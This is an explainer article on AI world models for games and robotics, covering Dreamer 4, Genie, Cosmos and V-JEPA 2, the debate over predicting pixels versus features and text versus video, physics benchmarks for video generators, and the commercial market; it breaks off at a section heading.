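Two of the design choices help keep the world model from predicting success too often. First, the policy receives the world model's state, but the world model doesn't receive the policy's task. If it did, it might learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to find diamonds. Second, Hafner and colleagues train the dynamics on an even sample of the recordings rather than on the successful stretches they use for imitation, because a model trained mostly on successes would predict success too often.

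Dreamer 4 learned to play the video game Minecraft only from 2,541 hours of recorded play, without practising in the game. Finding a diamond in Minecraft takes about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent made an iron pickaxe, a late milestone, in 29% of hour-long episodes, compared with 11% for a vision-language-action model that imitated the same recordings. It found a diamond in 0.7% of episodes, and was the first agent to do so from recordings alone.

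### Where the actions come from

If the recordings include actions, the developer can supply them directly to the model. Cosmos 3 uses one network in three ways by changing which tokens start as noise. The network predicts the result of a movement when given clean actions and noisy video. It infers which movement explains a change when given clean video and noisy actions. When both are noisy, it generates a movement and its result together, so it acts as a policy.

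Hafner and colleagues measured how many action labels a model needs. They trained it on all 2,541 hours of Minecraft video but revealed the actions for only part of it. With 10 hours of labels, the model closed 53% of the gap in PSNR between having no labels and having all of them, and with 100 hours it closed 85%. When they gave labels only for the game's ordinary landscape, the model still closed 76% of the gap in two very different-looking regions that it had seen only in unlabelled video. The controls were the same in every region, however, so a new robot body would be a harder test.

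For video without action labels, Bruce and colleagues infer a *latent action* from each pair of frames:

1. An encoder looks at the frames so far and at the next frame, and outputs a vector.
2. The system replaces the vector with the nearest of only eight codebook entries.
3. A decoder has to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and that one entry.

A choice among eight entries carries only three bits, so the entry has to summarise what changed, as RepWAM's four numbers do. After training, Bruce and colleagues discard the encoder and the decoder and keep the eight entries. A player picks a number from 0 to 7, and the dynamics model predicts the next frame. The player isn't told what the numbers do but can learn them like the buttons on a new controller, because each keeps its meaning from scene to scene. In a version trained on robot videos, some of the entries came to mean down,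 up and left.

Inferring actions works better from raw pixels than from tokens. For the robot videos, Bruce and colleagues generated clips using either inferred or random actions, then measured how much closer the inferred actions brought the clips to the real video. The advantage was 2.07 decibels when the encoder received pixels and 1.65 when it received tokens, probably because the tokeniser had already discarded some of the motion.

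A latent action represents a visible change, which need not correspond to any motor command. If a cup slides left, the code may be the same whether the robot pushed it, a person pulled the tablecloth or the table tilted. The same push can get different codes on a dry table and a wet one. If a gripper squeezes harder and nothing moves, there is no change to encode. In first-person video, turning the head changes nearly every pixel and may use up codes needed for finger movements. The encoder also sees the next frame, so a code can include the outcome. A user can then select "the cup slides off", which a robot cannot command.

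Developers therefore need some labelled data to translate latent actions into real ones. Bruce and colleagues used their frozen encoder to label videos of expert play in CoinRun, a platform game, and trained a policy to predict the latent actions. With as few as 200 examples of real button presses to translate its predictions, the policy did as well as one trained entirely on real actions. CoinRun was an easy case because it has only a few buttons. *VideoWorld* (2025) describes related systems, including LAPA, which uses latent actions to pretrain vision-language-action models. The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* reports on a larger attempt, in which NVIDIA inferred latent actions from 44,000 hours of first-person human video and then trained the model further on the robot it was to simulate.

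### Why rollouts drift

An early error in a rollout carries over into the later steps, where it can grow or shrink. Suppose a model misplaces the cup by 1 millimetre at each step and also carries forward the error it already has, multiplied by some factor g:

new error = g × old error + 1 mm

The factor g depends on the physics. It is below 1 if the cup is settling into a hollow, because different starting points lead to nearly the same place, and above 1 if the cup is teetering on an edge, where small differences grow.

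| Steps | g = 0.95 | g = 1 | g = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 mm | 10 mm | 13 mm |
| 50 | 18 mm | 50 mm | 209 mm |
| 100 | 20 mm | 100 mm | 2,610 mm |

After 100 steps, or about four seconds at 24 frames a second, the same model with the same accuracy per step can be 2 centimetres out or more than 2 metres. Real models have a further problem because they train on genuine frames but then have to continue from their own flawed ones, which they have never seen. Oh notes that the accumulated errors can also bias the decisions of a policy that learns from the rollouts.

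One way to reduce errors that build up over successive predictions is to train the model on its own output. V-JEPA 2-AC's training includes two-step rollouts, in which the second prediction builds on the first. Hafner and colleagues add a little noise to past frames when they generate new ones, which makes the model less sensitive to small flaws. They also train the network to predict the clean frame instead of the direction towards it, because small errors in the direction build up over a long video. Calculating the loss on clean frames as well improved the quality score from 326 to 151 (lower is better).

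Another remedy is to take fewer steps. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to propose reachable states and a second to find the actions that lead from each to the next. In its navigation and manipulation tasks, performance was 135% higher than when a single model planned every step.

Forgetting is a separate problem from drift. A model that predicts from only the last few frames loses anything that has been out of view for longer than that. Willison (2024) observed that in Oasis, a playable imitation of Minecraft, looking straight up at the sky caused the landscape to be replaced with a new one. The first Genie used 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds, while Dreamer 4 uses 9.6 seconds. DreamerV3's memory has no fixed time limit, but it has to fit into one vector. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*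 (2026) describes variants that replace this memory with a transformer or a state-space model, a network designed for long sequences.

A world model can also store its memory as a 3D scene. World Labs' Atlas stores views with their camera positions, so it can look up what was at a given spot no matter how long ago the camera left. Starling Lab (2026) contrasts Gaussian splatting, which builds a scene from photographs of a real place, with Genie 3, which generates each frame as the user moves. Stored geometry works for things that stay still, such as walls and tables. If a cup was sliding when the camera turned away, the geometry contains only its old position, and a dynamics model still has to predict where it went.

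### How long generated worlds stay consistent

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. It can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit of Genie 3, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*. But in DeepMind's own announcement of Genie 3, *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) put that model's consistency at "a few minutes". The newer figure most likely refers to memory, since Beebom's *Google's New Genie 3 AI Lets You Create Interactive Worlds* gives Genie 3 a visual memory of one minute. The same article gives Genie 2 a total running time of 10 to 20 seconds.

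SMARTmania's *Genie 4* reports that DeepMind admits details can still change and objects can fail to persist in Genie 4, especially in longer simulations, after several complex edits or as the user moves around. Continuous interaction lasts a few minutes at most.

Among Genie 4's rivals, DreamDojo runs at 10 frames a second and stays stable for over a minute. Runway's GWM Worlds 2 also responds to users in real time, but the press reports on Genie 4 that mention it don't say how long its rollouts last. These figures are hard to compare because a rollout can count as stable if the picture holds together, even when a cup in the scene has moved for no reason. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* calls two minutes short for a game or a long training run. Two minutes would be enough to practise picking up a cup, but not to clear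 a kitchen.

### The dispute over pixels

Yann LeCun, one of V-JEPA 2's authors, is the best-known critic of world models that predict pixels. The argument in *V-JEPA 2* has four premises:

1. Recordings of robots in action are scarce, so a world model has to learn mostly by watching.
2. Much of what a video shows is unpredictable, such as the position of each blade of grass.
3. Pixel prediction makes a model work on those details anyway, while feature prediction lets it concentrate on what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object.
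4. A robot has to compare many possible futures before it acts, and generating each as video takes too much computation.

Nearly everyone agrees that robot data is scarce, and Genie, DreamDojo and Dreamer 4 also start from that premise. No one claims that a model can predict every blade of grass. A denoising model only has to generate plausible grass, so the disagreement is about how much capacity it wastes on such detail.

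Some evidence supports LeCun on this point. *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025) reports that when researchers put real-world scenes behind the objects in Dreamer's tasks, DreamerPro, a version that doesn't rebuild images, outperformed the original more than fivefold. Dreamer 4, which uses a tokeniser trained to rebuild pixels, provides evidence against him. A policy that imitated Minecraft players did better with Dreamer 4's internal features than with those of Gemma 3, a vision-language model with far more pretraining. The two results may be compatible, however, because Minecraft's blocky landscape has less irrelevant detail than real-world scenes.

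The third premise also has a gap, because details that are hard to predict can still be important. For example, it is hard to predict whether a cup on the very edge of a table will fall, but it matters a great deal. The outcome depends on a few millimetres in the cup's position, and the JEPA objective doesn't ensure that the features keep that detail. Assran and colleagues accept that their model can't plan with information that its features lack.

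Assran and colleagues made a direct comparison relevant to the fourth premise. They adapted an early Cosmos model to the robot data used for V-JEPA 2-AC and had both models plan on one graphics card. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidate actions. V-JEPA 2-AC picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 50%, while Cosmos failed every trial with both objects.

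Meta's test is strong evidence that planning with Cosmos was slower, but weaker evidence that predicting pixels makes plans worse. Each task had about ten trials, Meta ran the test on a rival's model, and Cosmos had fewer candidate actions to choose from. Cosmos also compared futures in its own latent space, so the test compared latents trained to reconstruct images with latents trained to be predictable. Denoising has since become faster, and Dreamer 4 generates over 20 frames a second on a single GPU, which undermines the claim that generating video is too slow for planning.

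Defenders of pixel prediction reply that people can see a model's errors by looking at its output. Hafner and colleagues had a person attempt 16 tasks inside several Minecraft models. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4 and 5 in the larger version of Oasis, which tended to add big structures after the player had placed a few blocks. V-JEPA 2 outputs vectors rather than pixels, so researchers have to train an additional classifier on them to find out what they contain.

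The other argument for pixel models is that they improve with scale. Bruce and colleagues found that training loss fell steadily as they enlarged their dynamics model from 40 million to 2.7 billion parameters. But V-JEPA 2 also improves with size, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee that a model predicts physical behavior more accurately.

*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 video models on pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes, such as a box just short of the point where it would tip off a table and the same box just past that point. A model passes only if it generates the correct outcome for both pictures. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time, but the best model averaged 18.3%. Models usually failed by generating the same outcome for both pictures, which happened in 72% of the real-world pairs and 89% of the simulated ones. Size helped little,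 with Cosmos-Predict2.5 scoring 10.3% and the largest Cosmos 3 model scoring 13.7%.

When Luo and colleagues stated the correct outcome in the prompt, the best model's score rose to 73.7%. Video models can often draw the right future, but they don't work out from the picture what that future is. The pictures did contain the information needed, since a vision-language model that answered in words was right 87.3% of the time on the real-world pairs, compared with 31.3% for the best video model. These results fit LeCun's suspicion that a model can learn appearances without learning what causes events. They don't show that feature prediction would do better, because the 11 models didn't include a JEPA.

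## Is text enough to learn how the physical world works?

In the Flip Test, a vision-language model that answered in words predicted whether a box would tip far more reliably than any of the video models. That is awkward for the usual case for world models, which holds that language models can't learn how the physical world works because they learn from text. The argument has three premises:

1. Text omits much of what a machine needs to know to act in the physical world.
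2. Video and records of interaction contain what text omits.
3. Training a model to predict those recordings extracts it.

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded the world-model company AMI Labs. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that language had turned out to be easy for machines but the real world had not, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Korea Herald report. Vincent Sitzmann, whose group at MIT works on world models, told Woods (2026) in *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* that "language is the wrong language for embodied intelligence."

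LeCun defended the second premise in Paris in July, arguing that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Sitzmann expresses the third premise in his hope for video models, which he sees as the first glimpse of "a universal simulator that understands how physics works just by looking at data". Fei-Fei Li relies on the same premise when she describes world models as learning the structure of space and time.

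In Seoul, LeCun supported his argument by saying that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, while any teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. But the teenager has already spent about 17 years moving around in the physical world. Self-driving systems also learn mostly from recordings of driving, so their shortcomings are at least as much evidence against the third premise as for the first.

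### A child's eyes and a chatbot's text

LeCun's best-known argument compares quantities of data. In early 2024 he gave these figures for a four-year-old and a large language model:

- Child: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million optic nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes
- Language model: 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

On these figures, the child has taken in more than 50 times as much data as the model. In later talks, LeCun lowered the estimate for each nerve fibre to 1 byte per second and raised the model's training data to 2 × 10¹³ tokens of 3 bytes each. The child then receives 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes and the model 6 × 10¹³, a ratio of about 2. The comparison depends too heavily on these assumptions to settle the question on its own.

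The deeper objection is that counting bytes doesn't measure useful information. Random static on a television screen is almost impossible to compress, so it takes more bytes to store than almost any other video, yet it teaches a viewer nothing. A child looking at a kitchen wall for an hour receives billions of bytes that barely change. Text can pack useful information into few bytes. The sentence "never put a hot glass in cold water" condenses the experience of many people who broke glasses.

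LeCun replies that redundancy helps, because a model can only learn to predict what is predictable, and the regularities in video are what it has to learn. This is a good answer to the claim that visual data is mostly waste, but it changes the argument. The relevant quantity becomes the amount of predictable structure that helps with acting, and nobody has measured that for either the child or the chatbot.

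Children also learn by acting on things. They drop cups from a high chair and see what happens, and children who are blind from birth still learn that cups fall. NVIDIA's DreamDojo learned from 44,000 hours of first-person human video, nearly three times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, but it didn't acquire a four-year-old's grasp of the world. Either its learning method is worse than a child's, or children get something from acting that video doesn't provide. More video alone seems unlikely to make up the difference.

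### What Mary would learn

Tran (2026), in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, argues that text is not enough, using a thought experiment that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1982. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has never seen any. Jackson argued that she learns something new when she leaves the room and sees colour. Tran asks readers to imagine that Mary is a language model, which would have the same gap in its knowledge however much text it trained on.

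Jackson's example is about experience, and it assumes that Mary can predict perfectly. She knows all the physical facts, so before leaving the room she can work out which wavelengths a red cup will reflect, how her retina will respond and what she will say when she sees it. A language model with Mary's knowledge would be an excellent planner for a robot, even if it lacked experience. Training on video would not obviously supply the missing experience either, because a camera turns the red cup into numbers that Mary already had.

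Some philosophers, including David Lewis, replied to Jackson that Mary gains the ability to recognise and imagine red, not a new fact. This reading fits robotics better, because catching a falling cup is also an ability. Researchers can't use the thought experiment to predict which abilities a system will learn from text, but they can test for those abilities by watching what the system does.

Tran also argues, without relying on Mary, that a language model learns from what people have written about colour, which is not the same as what they know about it. Similarly, almost nobody writes down how hard they grip a cup or how they adjust when it turns out to be full. This is the best argument for the first premise. It also identifies the main difference between Mary, who has all the facts, and a language model, which has only those somebody recorded.

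Text does record the general laws of motion, and very well. Suppose somebody throws a ball at an angle θ and it lands at the height it started from. Ignoring air resistance, textbooks give its maximum height H and its range R as

H = v² sin²θ / 2g and R = v² sin 2θ / g

so H/R = (tan θ)/4, which is exactly 1/4 for a throw at 45 degrees. The speed v and the strength of gravity g cancel out. A language model can derive this without having seen a ball. What it can't get from any book is where this particular ball is now and how fast it is moving. The first premise is therefore much stronger for states than for laws. A robot needs both, and it needs them quickly.

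### Maps inside language models

A language model could repeat the textbook formula without representing anything about balls, so researchers have looked inside these models for something closer to Craik's small-scale model. In the classic experiment, described in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or giving it the rules. It learned to propose legal moves almost without error.

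Li and colleagues then trained a *probe*, a small separate network that predicts the contents of each square from the language model's internal activations. The probe got fewer than 2% of squares wrong. This shows only that the activations contain the information, so they also edited the activations to change the colour of a piece. The model's next moves changed to fit the altered board, which is good evidence that it was using the board representation.

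In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark applied the method to real geography. They fed place names to Llama 2, a general language model, and fitted a simple linear formula:

latitude ≈ w · h + b

where h is the list of activations for the name, and w and b are numbers that the probe learns. A second formula gave the longitude. Together they placed cities around the world roughly where they belong, although the results were much rougher for places within New York City. That pattern is what one would expect from text, which mentions that Lyon is south of Paris far more often than it mentions which side of the street a shop is on.

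The best-known evidence on the other side also comes from New York. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, and it gave nearly perfect routes. When they blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed. According to Quanta Magazine, this happened because the model had learned "bags of heuristics", or disconnected rules of thumb, rather than a consistent street map, which would have let it find detours.

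In 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary motion. It predicted where the planets would go, but when the researchers trained it further to output the forces between the planets, its answers implied a law that made no physical sense and changed from one sample to another. Because the model learned from sequences of positions rather than English, its failure suggests that the trouble comes from learning by prediction, which world models also do.

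Research hasn't settled whether text is enough. Language models form internal representations of boards and maps that can work well enough for ordinary use but fail after a small change. The evidence on video models is similar. According to *Principia* (2026), probing studies suggest that video generators encode some 3D structure and motion, but encoding these doesn't ensure that their videos obey physical laws.

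### What current models get wrong in pictures

As of 2026, the leading language-based models also learn from images, so their results can't show what text alone would teach, but they do show how well a language model can do with both. *FlowBench* (2026) tests models on spatial questions about pictures, such as which object is closer or how many objects lie within a given distance. On photographs of real scenes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat the pooled human participants in every category, even at a low reasoning setting. On simulated scenes, humans outscored all the base models.

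The humans had the most trouble with distances. They correctly answered 87.2% of questions about relations, such as which object is to the left, but only 71.3% of questions with a threshold in centimetres. GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% on relations and 85.6% on distances. Humans also tended to overlook the effects of movement: they scored 84% when a movement left the answer unchanged but 68.5% when it changed the answer. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is approximate, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that systems built around language have no grasp of space.

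Models do less well on other tests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a group of coffee mugs, and the model has to count those in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants to measure whether a model is right consistently.

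The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and each solved every family of questions at least once in repeated attempts. When they had to be right every time, across repeats and variants, the average fell to 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. More time to reason helped a lot on text and symbolic questions but far less on visual ones, which suggests that the model makes the error when it takes in the picture and can't repair it by reasoning afterwards. A tokeniser or image encoder that drops the steam would have that effect, although Kelly and colleagues' results don't isolate the cause.

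These scores don't represent how models do on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only original questions that at least one model from a panel got wrong in May and June 2026. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports significant gains over the past six months.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) is much harder. Before GPT-6 Astra was added to the results, eight models all failed 461 of the 2,876 items in each of three runs. Among the counting questions, every model failed the same 61.8%. For a robot clearing a table, miscounting the cups is a more serious error than being off by a centimetre. GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max on perceiving colour.

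### How dead is the dead end?

The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that LeCun considers language models a dead end for reaching human-level intelligence. It also quotes him as accepting that they are very good at generating code and will become more useful. His claim is about the method's limits, so listing products that work doesn't refute it.

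Language models' achievements have nevertheless become hard to reconcile with the weaker arguments for the claim, such as the argument that the models merely imitate the structure of language. Kelly and colleagues mention gold-medal results at the world finals of a programming contest, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in the proof-checking language Lean. Imitating how mathematicians write is not enough to produce proofs that a computer accepts.

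LeCun's explanation in Seoul was that programming and mathematics involve predictable sequences, while most information about the real world is much harder to predict. There is some truth in this, but "predictable" is a poor description of proofs that had eluded mathematicians for generations. A better distinction may be that a computer can check a proof or run a program within seconds, so a model can practise on millions of them, while nothing comparable exists for physical tasks such as wiping up coffee. If so, the obstacle is a shortage of practice with feedback, which a video model would face too.

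The claim that language-based AI is a "dead end" was wrong as a general verdict by late 2026, though it remains plausible that text alone won't produce a competent household robot. That narrower forecast is becoming harder to test because the developers of leading language models now also train them on images and video.

### What a camera can't record

Even if text is not enough, video may not contain what is missing. Take two balls that collide without friction. Momentum is conserved, so

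m₁Δv₁ + m₂Δv₂ = 0, and therefore m₁/m₂ = −Δv₂/Δv₁

where m is each ball's mass and Δv is its change in velocity. A camera can capture the changes in velocity, which give the ratio of the masses. It can't give the masses themselves. If both balls were ten times heavier, the video would be identical. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) makes this point about momentum and kinetic energy, which can be impossible to determine from a video because more than one value fits the same footage.

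A robot about to lift a coffee pot faces this problem, because an opaque pot looks the same full or empty and the right grip depends on which it is. Force sensors in the robot's wrist can detect the difference as soon as it starts to lift, but ordinary video doesn't record force. The second premise is therefore much more likely to hold for records of interaction than for video, and almost all the data that developers can collect in bulk is video.

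Video models can also fail when the outcome depends on a small visual difference. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) describes cases in which a ball was within about a pixel of the width of a gap. Nobody could have told from the picture whether the ball would fit, so the model generated a plausible video with the wrong outcome. The survey *World Models* treats as an open question whether a model can learn how the world works from passively recorded video or must act on the world to do so.

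### Laws or nearest examples?

Kang and colleagues' main experiment tests the third premise under conditions that favour it. They built a simple two-dimensional simulator in which balls move at constant speed, collide or fall along a curve. The video contained everything the model needed. All the balls had the same density, so the model could work out a ball's mass from its size, and three frames were enough to work out its speed.

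The researchers trained diffusion models from scratch on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million clips. Each model received the first three frames of a clip and generated the rest. A program then located the balls in each frame and calculated the average difference between their velocities in the generated clip and in the simulator.

For constant motion, with speeds and sizes in the range used for training, the error fell from 0.022 for the smallest model and dataset to 0.012 for a model of 310 million parameters trained on 3 million clips. The measuring program had an error of 0.010, so the larger model's predictions were almost perfect. When the speeds or sizes were outside the training range, its error was 0.427, about 35 times as high. More data didn't reliably reduce this error, which was 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 for a medium-sized model as the dataset grew.

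These models had to learn that a ball keeps moving at the same speed, which is about the simplest law in physics. What they did instead becomes clear from several follow-up tests:

- Kang and colleagues trained a model on slow balls and fast balls but none in between. Given a ball of medium speed, the model tended to speed it up or slow it down to match one of the two groups. When the gap in the training speeds was narrower, it usually got the speed right.
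- Another model learned from fast balls moving in both directions. When it received a slow ball moving right, the ball sometimes turned round and went left, apparently because a reversed clip was the closest match.
- A third model had seen only red balls and blue squares. Given a red square, it turned the square into a ball, and it made this kind of error in all 1,400 test cases.

Kang and colleagues conclude that the models copy the nearest training example. When examples conflict, colour matters most in deciding which is nearest, then size, velocity and shape. For a robot, the order of importance should be closer to the reverse because a missing handle, unlike a new colour, changes how a cup behaves.

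A more complex test gave more encouraging results. Each scene combined four of eight types of object, such as jars, bars and balls, giving 70 possible combinations. Kang and colleagues kept ten combinations for testing. When the largest model was trained on 6 of the others, human judges called 67% of its videos physically abnormal. The figure fell to 18% with 30 combinations and 10% with 60. For a smaller model trained on the same 60 combinations, it was 24%. Training sets with more combinations also had more clips, so the effects of variety and quantity are partly mixed, but variety clearly helped the models recombine what they had seen.

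Defenders of video models can point out that these networks were tiny by today's standards and were not trained on real footage. The training data for a large model built on internet video includes many more speeds, colours and shapes, so fewer situations fall outside it. That may be how such models succeed in practice, and it may be enough for many uses. But covering more situations is different from learning the physical law, and the model's limits depend on which situations people have filmed.

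### Physics exams for video models

Current models do badly when researchers measure the physics in their videos. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 40 experiments, each with an opening image and a description of what should happen. Software tracked the objects in the resulting 1,280 videos and compared their motion with the relevant law. For the ball thrown at 45 degrees, it checked whether the maximum height was a quarter of the range. Using ratios made it unnecessary to convert pixels to metres.

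Each video gets a score from 0 to 100, with up to 15 points for visual consistency and up to 85 for correct physics. A video gets no physics points if its objects vanish or change identity too often.

| Experiment | Seedance 2.5 | Cosmos 3 Super | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water levels in connected vessels | 97.0 | 97.7 | 96.5 |
| Free fall | 29.5 | 34.5 | 26.6 |
| Ball thrown at an angle | 29.1 | 17.3 | 17.7 |
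| Collision of equal masses | 25.4 | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| Melting ice and the water level | 95.6 | 15.0 | 14.3 |
| Melting ice with a stone inside | 15.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| All 40 experiments | 57.8 | 42.5 | 38.9 |

Seedance, from ByteDance, had the best overall score. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, which is built for robots and vehicles, came third. The models did best at arrangements that settle into a steady state and worst at events that unfold over time. In free fall, distance should grow with the square of time, so a ball that has fallen 1 unit after one interval should have fallen 4 after two and 9 after three. Every free-fall video looked consistent, and that consistency alone accounted for at least 12 points of the 26.6 average.

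In the first ice experiment, plain ice melts while floating in fresh water. The water level stays the same, so a model can get this right by leaving the waterline alone. In the second, the ice holds a stone, and the level drops when the stone sinks, because the stone displaces its weight in water while the ice keeps it afloat but only its volume afterward. Seedance scored 95.6 on the first and received no physics points on the second. Either copying a familiar picture or failing to show the stone sinking could explain this result.

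Gao and colleagues checked their software on animations that follow physical laws exactly, and these scored 97.5 on average. When the software ranked pairs of generated videos, it agreed with a human 52% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 57% of the time, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

Li, Fang and colleagues relied on people instead in *WorldModelBench* (2025), collecting 67,000 human labels on videos that 14 models generated from 350 prompts in areas such as robotics and driving. For physics, the labels record whether a video breaks any of five rules, for example by letting objects float or pass through each other. This yes-or-no grading catches a robot arm hanging in mid-air, but it would miss a cup that falls at a constant speed, which Gao and colleagues' measurements would catch.

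Physics-IQ compares generated videos with real ones of 66 experiments, each filmed twice from three angles. A model sees the start of an experiment and generates the next five seconds, which are scored on where, when and how much things move. The score is relative to how closely the two real takes match each other. If they overlap by 0.8 on some measure and the generated video overlaps with the first take by 0.4, the model gets half marks on that measure. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) credits the original test with showing that realistic appearance and physical understanding are largely unrelated.

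The audit by Rädsch and colleagues also found that 69 of the benchmark's 198 test videos had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. One prompt described a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck but did not indicate its speed, so a model had no basis for predicting whether the ball would reach the duck. After the team corrected such problems, Wan 2.2 dropped from first to third among the six models ranked, and P-Video dropped from fourth to last.

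Prompts can also reveal the outcome a video model is supposed to predict. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when a video model shows an apple falling, it may only be following a text prompt that says the apple falls. The Flip Test results support this, since the best model did far better when the prompt stated the outcome. What looks like physical knowledge in a video model can therefore come partly from the person or language model that wrote the prompt.

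IntPhys 2, which researchers at Meta released in 2025, doesn't use prompts. It shows possible and impossible versions of the same event, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen, and checks whether a model can tell them apart. Most models scored about 50%, the same as guessing, while people were almost always right. Newer models may do better. But when *Principia*, from September 2026, tested six video generators and four vision-language models using more than 500 real scenes, none scored above 0.42, despite scoring about 0.8 on standard visual tests. Larger models were no more consistent with physics than smaller ones.

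Vision-language models did poorly on *Principia*. Gao and colleagues also cite a test in which GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, correctly answered 88.4% of questions about the objects in videos but only 64.6% of those about the physics. Neither vision-language models nor video generators have shown a dependable grasp of mechanics from pictures. The third premise is the weakest of the three, at least for models that generate video. Most of these tests leave out feature-predicting models such as LeCun's V-JEPA 2, because those models produce no video to measure.

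### Using both

It makes sense to combine text and video if text conveys physical laws well but states poorly, and video captures appearances but is a poor guide to laws. The Flip Test suggests that a vision-language model could work out that the box will tip, and a video model could then generate the fall in enough detail for a robot to use. Cosmos 3 already trains on text, video and actions together.

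Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde* contrasts LeCun's earlier insistence on the limits of language models with how his company, AMI, presents world models, as a complementary path for more complex tasks. This is a change of emphasis, since LeCun was still saying in Seoul that the next breakthrough won't come from language models.

Combining the two doesn't remove the uncertainty about what video can teach. Tran describes both ways of building a world model as bets. The bet behind video generators is that a model that produces accurate enough images of what happens next will learn the structure of the world. Sitzmann's position is best understood as a bet of this kind. He told Woods that early attempts to adapt language models to robots "kind of worked, but not really", and he expects video models to change robotics dramatically within a decade.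 He also acknowledges that "pixels don't control a robot" and compares video models to goldfish because their memory is so short.

Large Video Planner, from Sitzmann's group, takes a picture of a desk and an instruction to pick up the mug, and generates a video of a hand doing so. The researchers then track the hand in the video and have a robot copy its path. The video supplies no grip force, so the robot still has to find out how heavy the mug is. Sitzmann's group is now looking at ways for robots to learn from touch and from exploring on their own. He describes a model that could work out a completely unfamiliar robot body as a goal decades away.

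## Why companies and investors fund world models

World Labs and AMI Labs raised just over $2 billion between them in February and March 2026, even though no video model had been shown to simulate mechanics reliably. Some customers don't need accurate mechanics. A film designer, for example, needs a kitchen that looks right from every angle, and can already buy a learned world model for that. A factory planner needs to know how long a pallet takes to cross the floor, and a robot maker needs a machine that won't drop a cup. Both still rely mostly on older technology.

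### What customers can buy

Renderers, the world models that generate scenes for games, film and design, are the most commercially mature kind, according to Zhang and colleagues. Examples include World Labs' Marble and Tencent's HY-World 2.0. An architect can use one to show a client a hospital wing before anyone builds it. According to World Labs' *Research & Insights*, the company opened Marble to everyone in November 2025. In January 2026 it added an API, which lets customers' software request a 3D world, and on 12 November it released Atlas with developer tools. Singh (2026), in *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises $1 billion in funding*, reported that Autodesk, which makes design software, invested $200 million in World Labs' February round and became an adviser.

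Games that generate themselves around the player are less advanced. Overworld, a small Rhode Island startup, is still building scenes that adapt as a character moves through them, according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

Simulating factories and vehicles is an established business, but it mostly doesn't use learned world models. Companies model factories and cities on platforms such as NVIDIA's Omniverse, where specialists have to build each environment. Zhang and colleagues expect world models to make this faster, so that a hospital could test a new emergency department layout, or an aerospace firm a new wing, at lower cost. They add that the learned version is at an early stage because physical data is scarce. The aerospace firm would also lose its savings if the model got the airflow over the wing wrong and the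 error was found only when the prototype flew.

In industrial prediction, customers pay for forecasts rather than pictures. For example, an operator at a chemical plant with hundreds of temperature and pressure sensors may want to know what will happen if a valve opens a little further. AMI Labs hopes to answer questions like this. IO+'s *Europe’s $1B AI bet* (2026) lists the company's target sectors as industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare. Plants already use control software built on equations that engineers fit to each process, so a learned model would have to be more accurate or cheaper to set up.

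Robot control is the market with the largest promises and the fewest products for sale. Some autonomous vehicles and warehouse robots work reliably within limited settings, but Zhang and colleagues consider planners the least mature of the three categories in Li's scheme. General Intuition, which trains models on recordings of video games, says its models can act in unfamiliar environments, including the real world. In September 2026 it opened a waitlist for partners who want early access, according to PocketGamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation* (2026).

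### AMI Labs and the research-first plan

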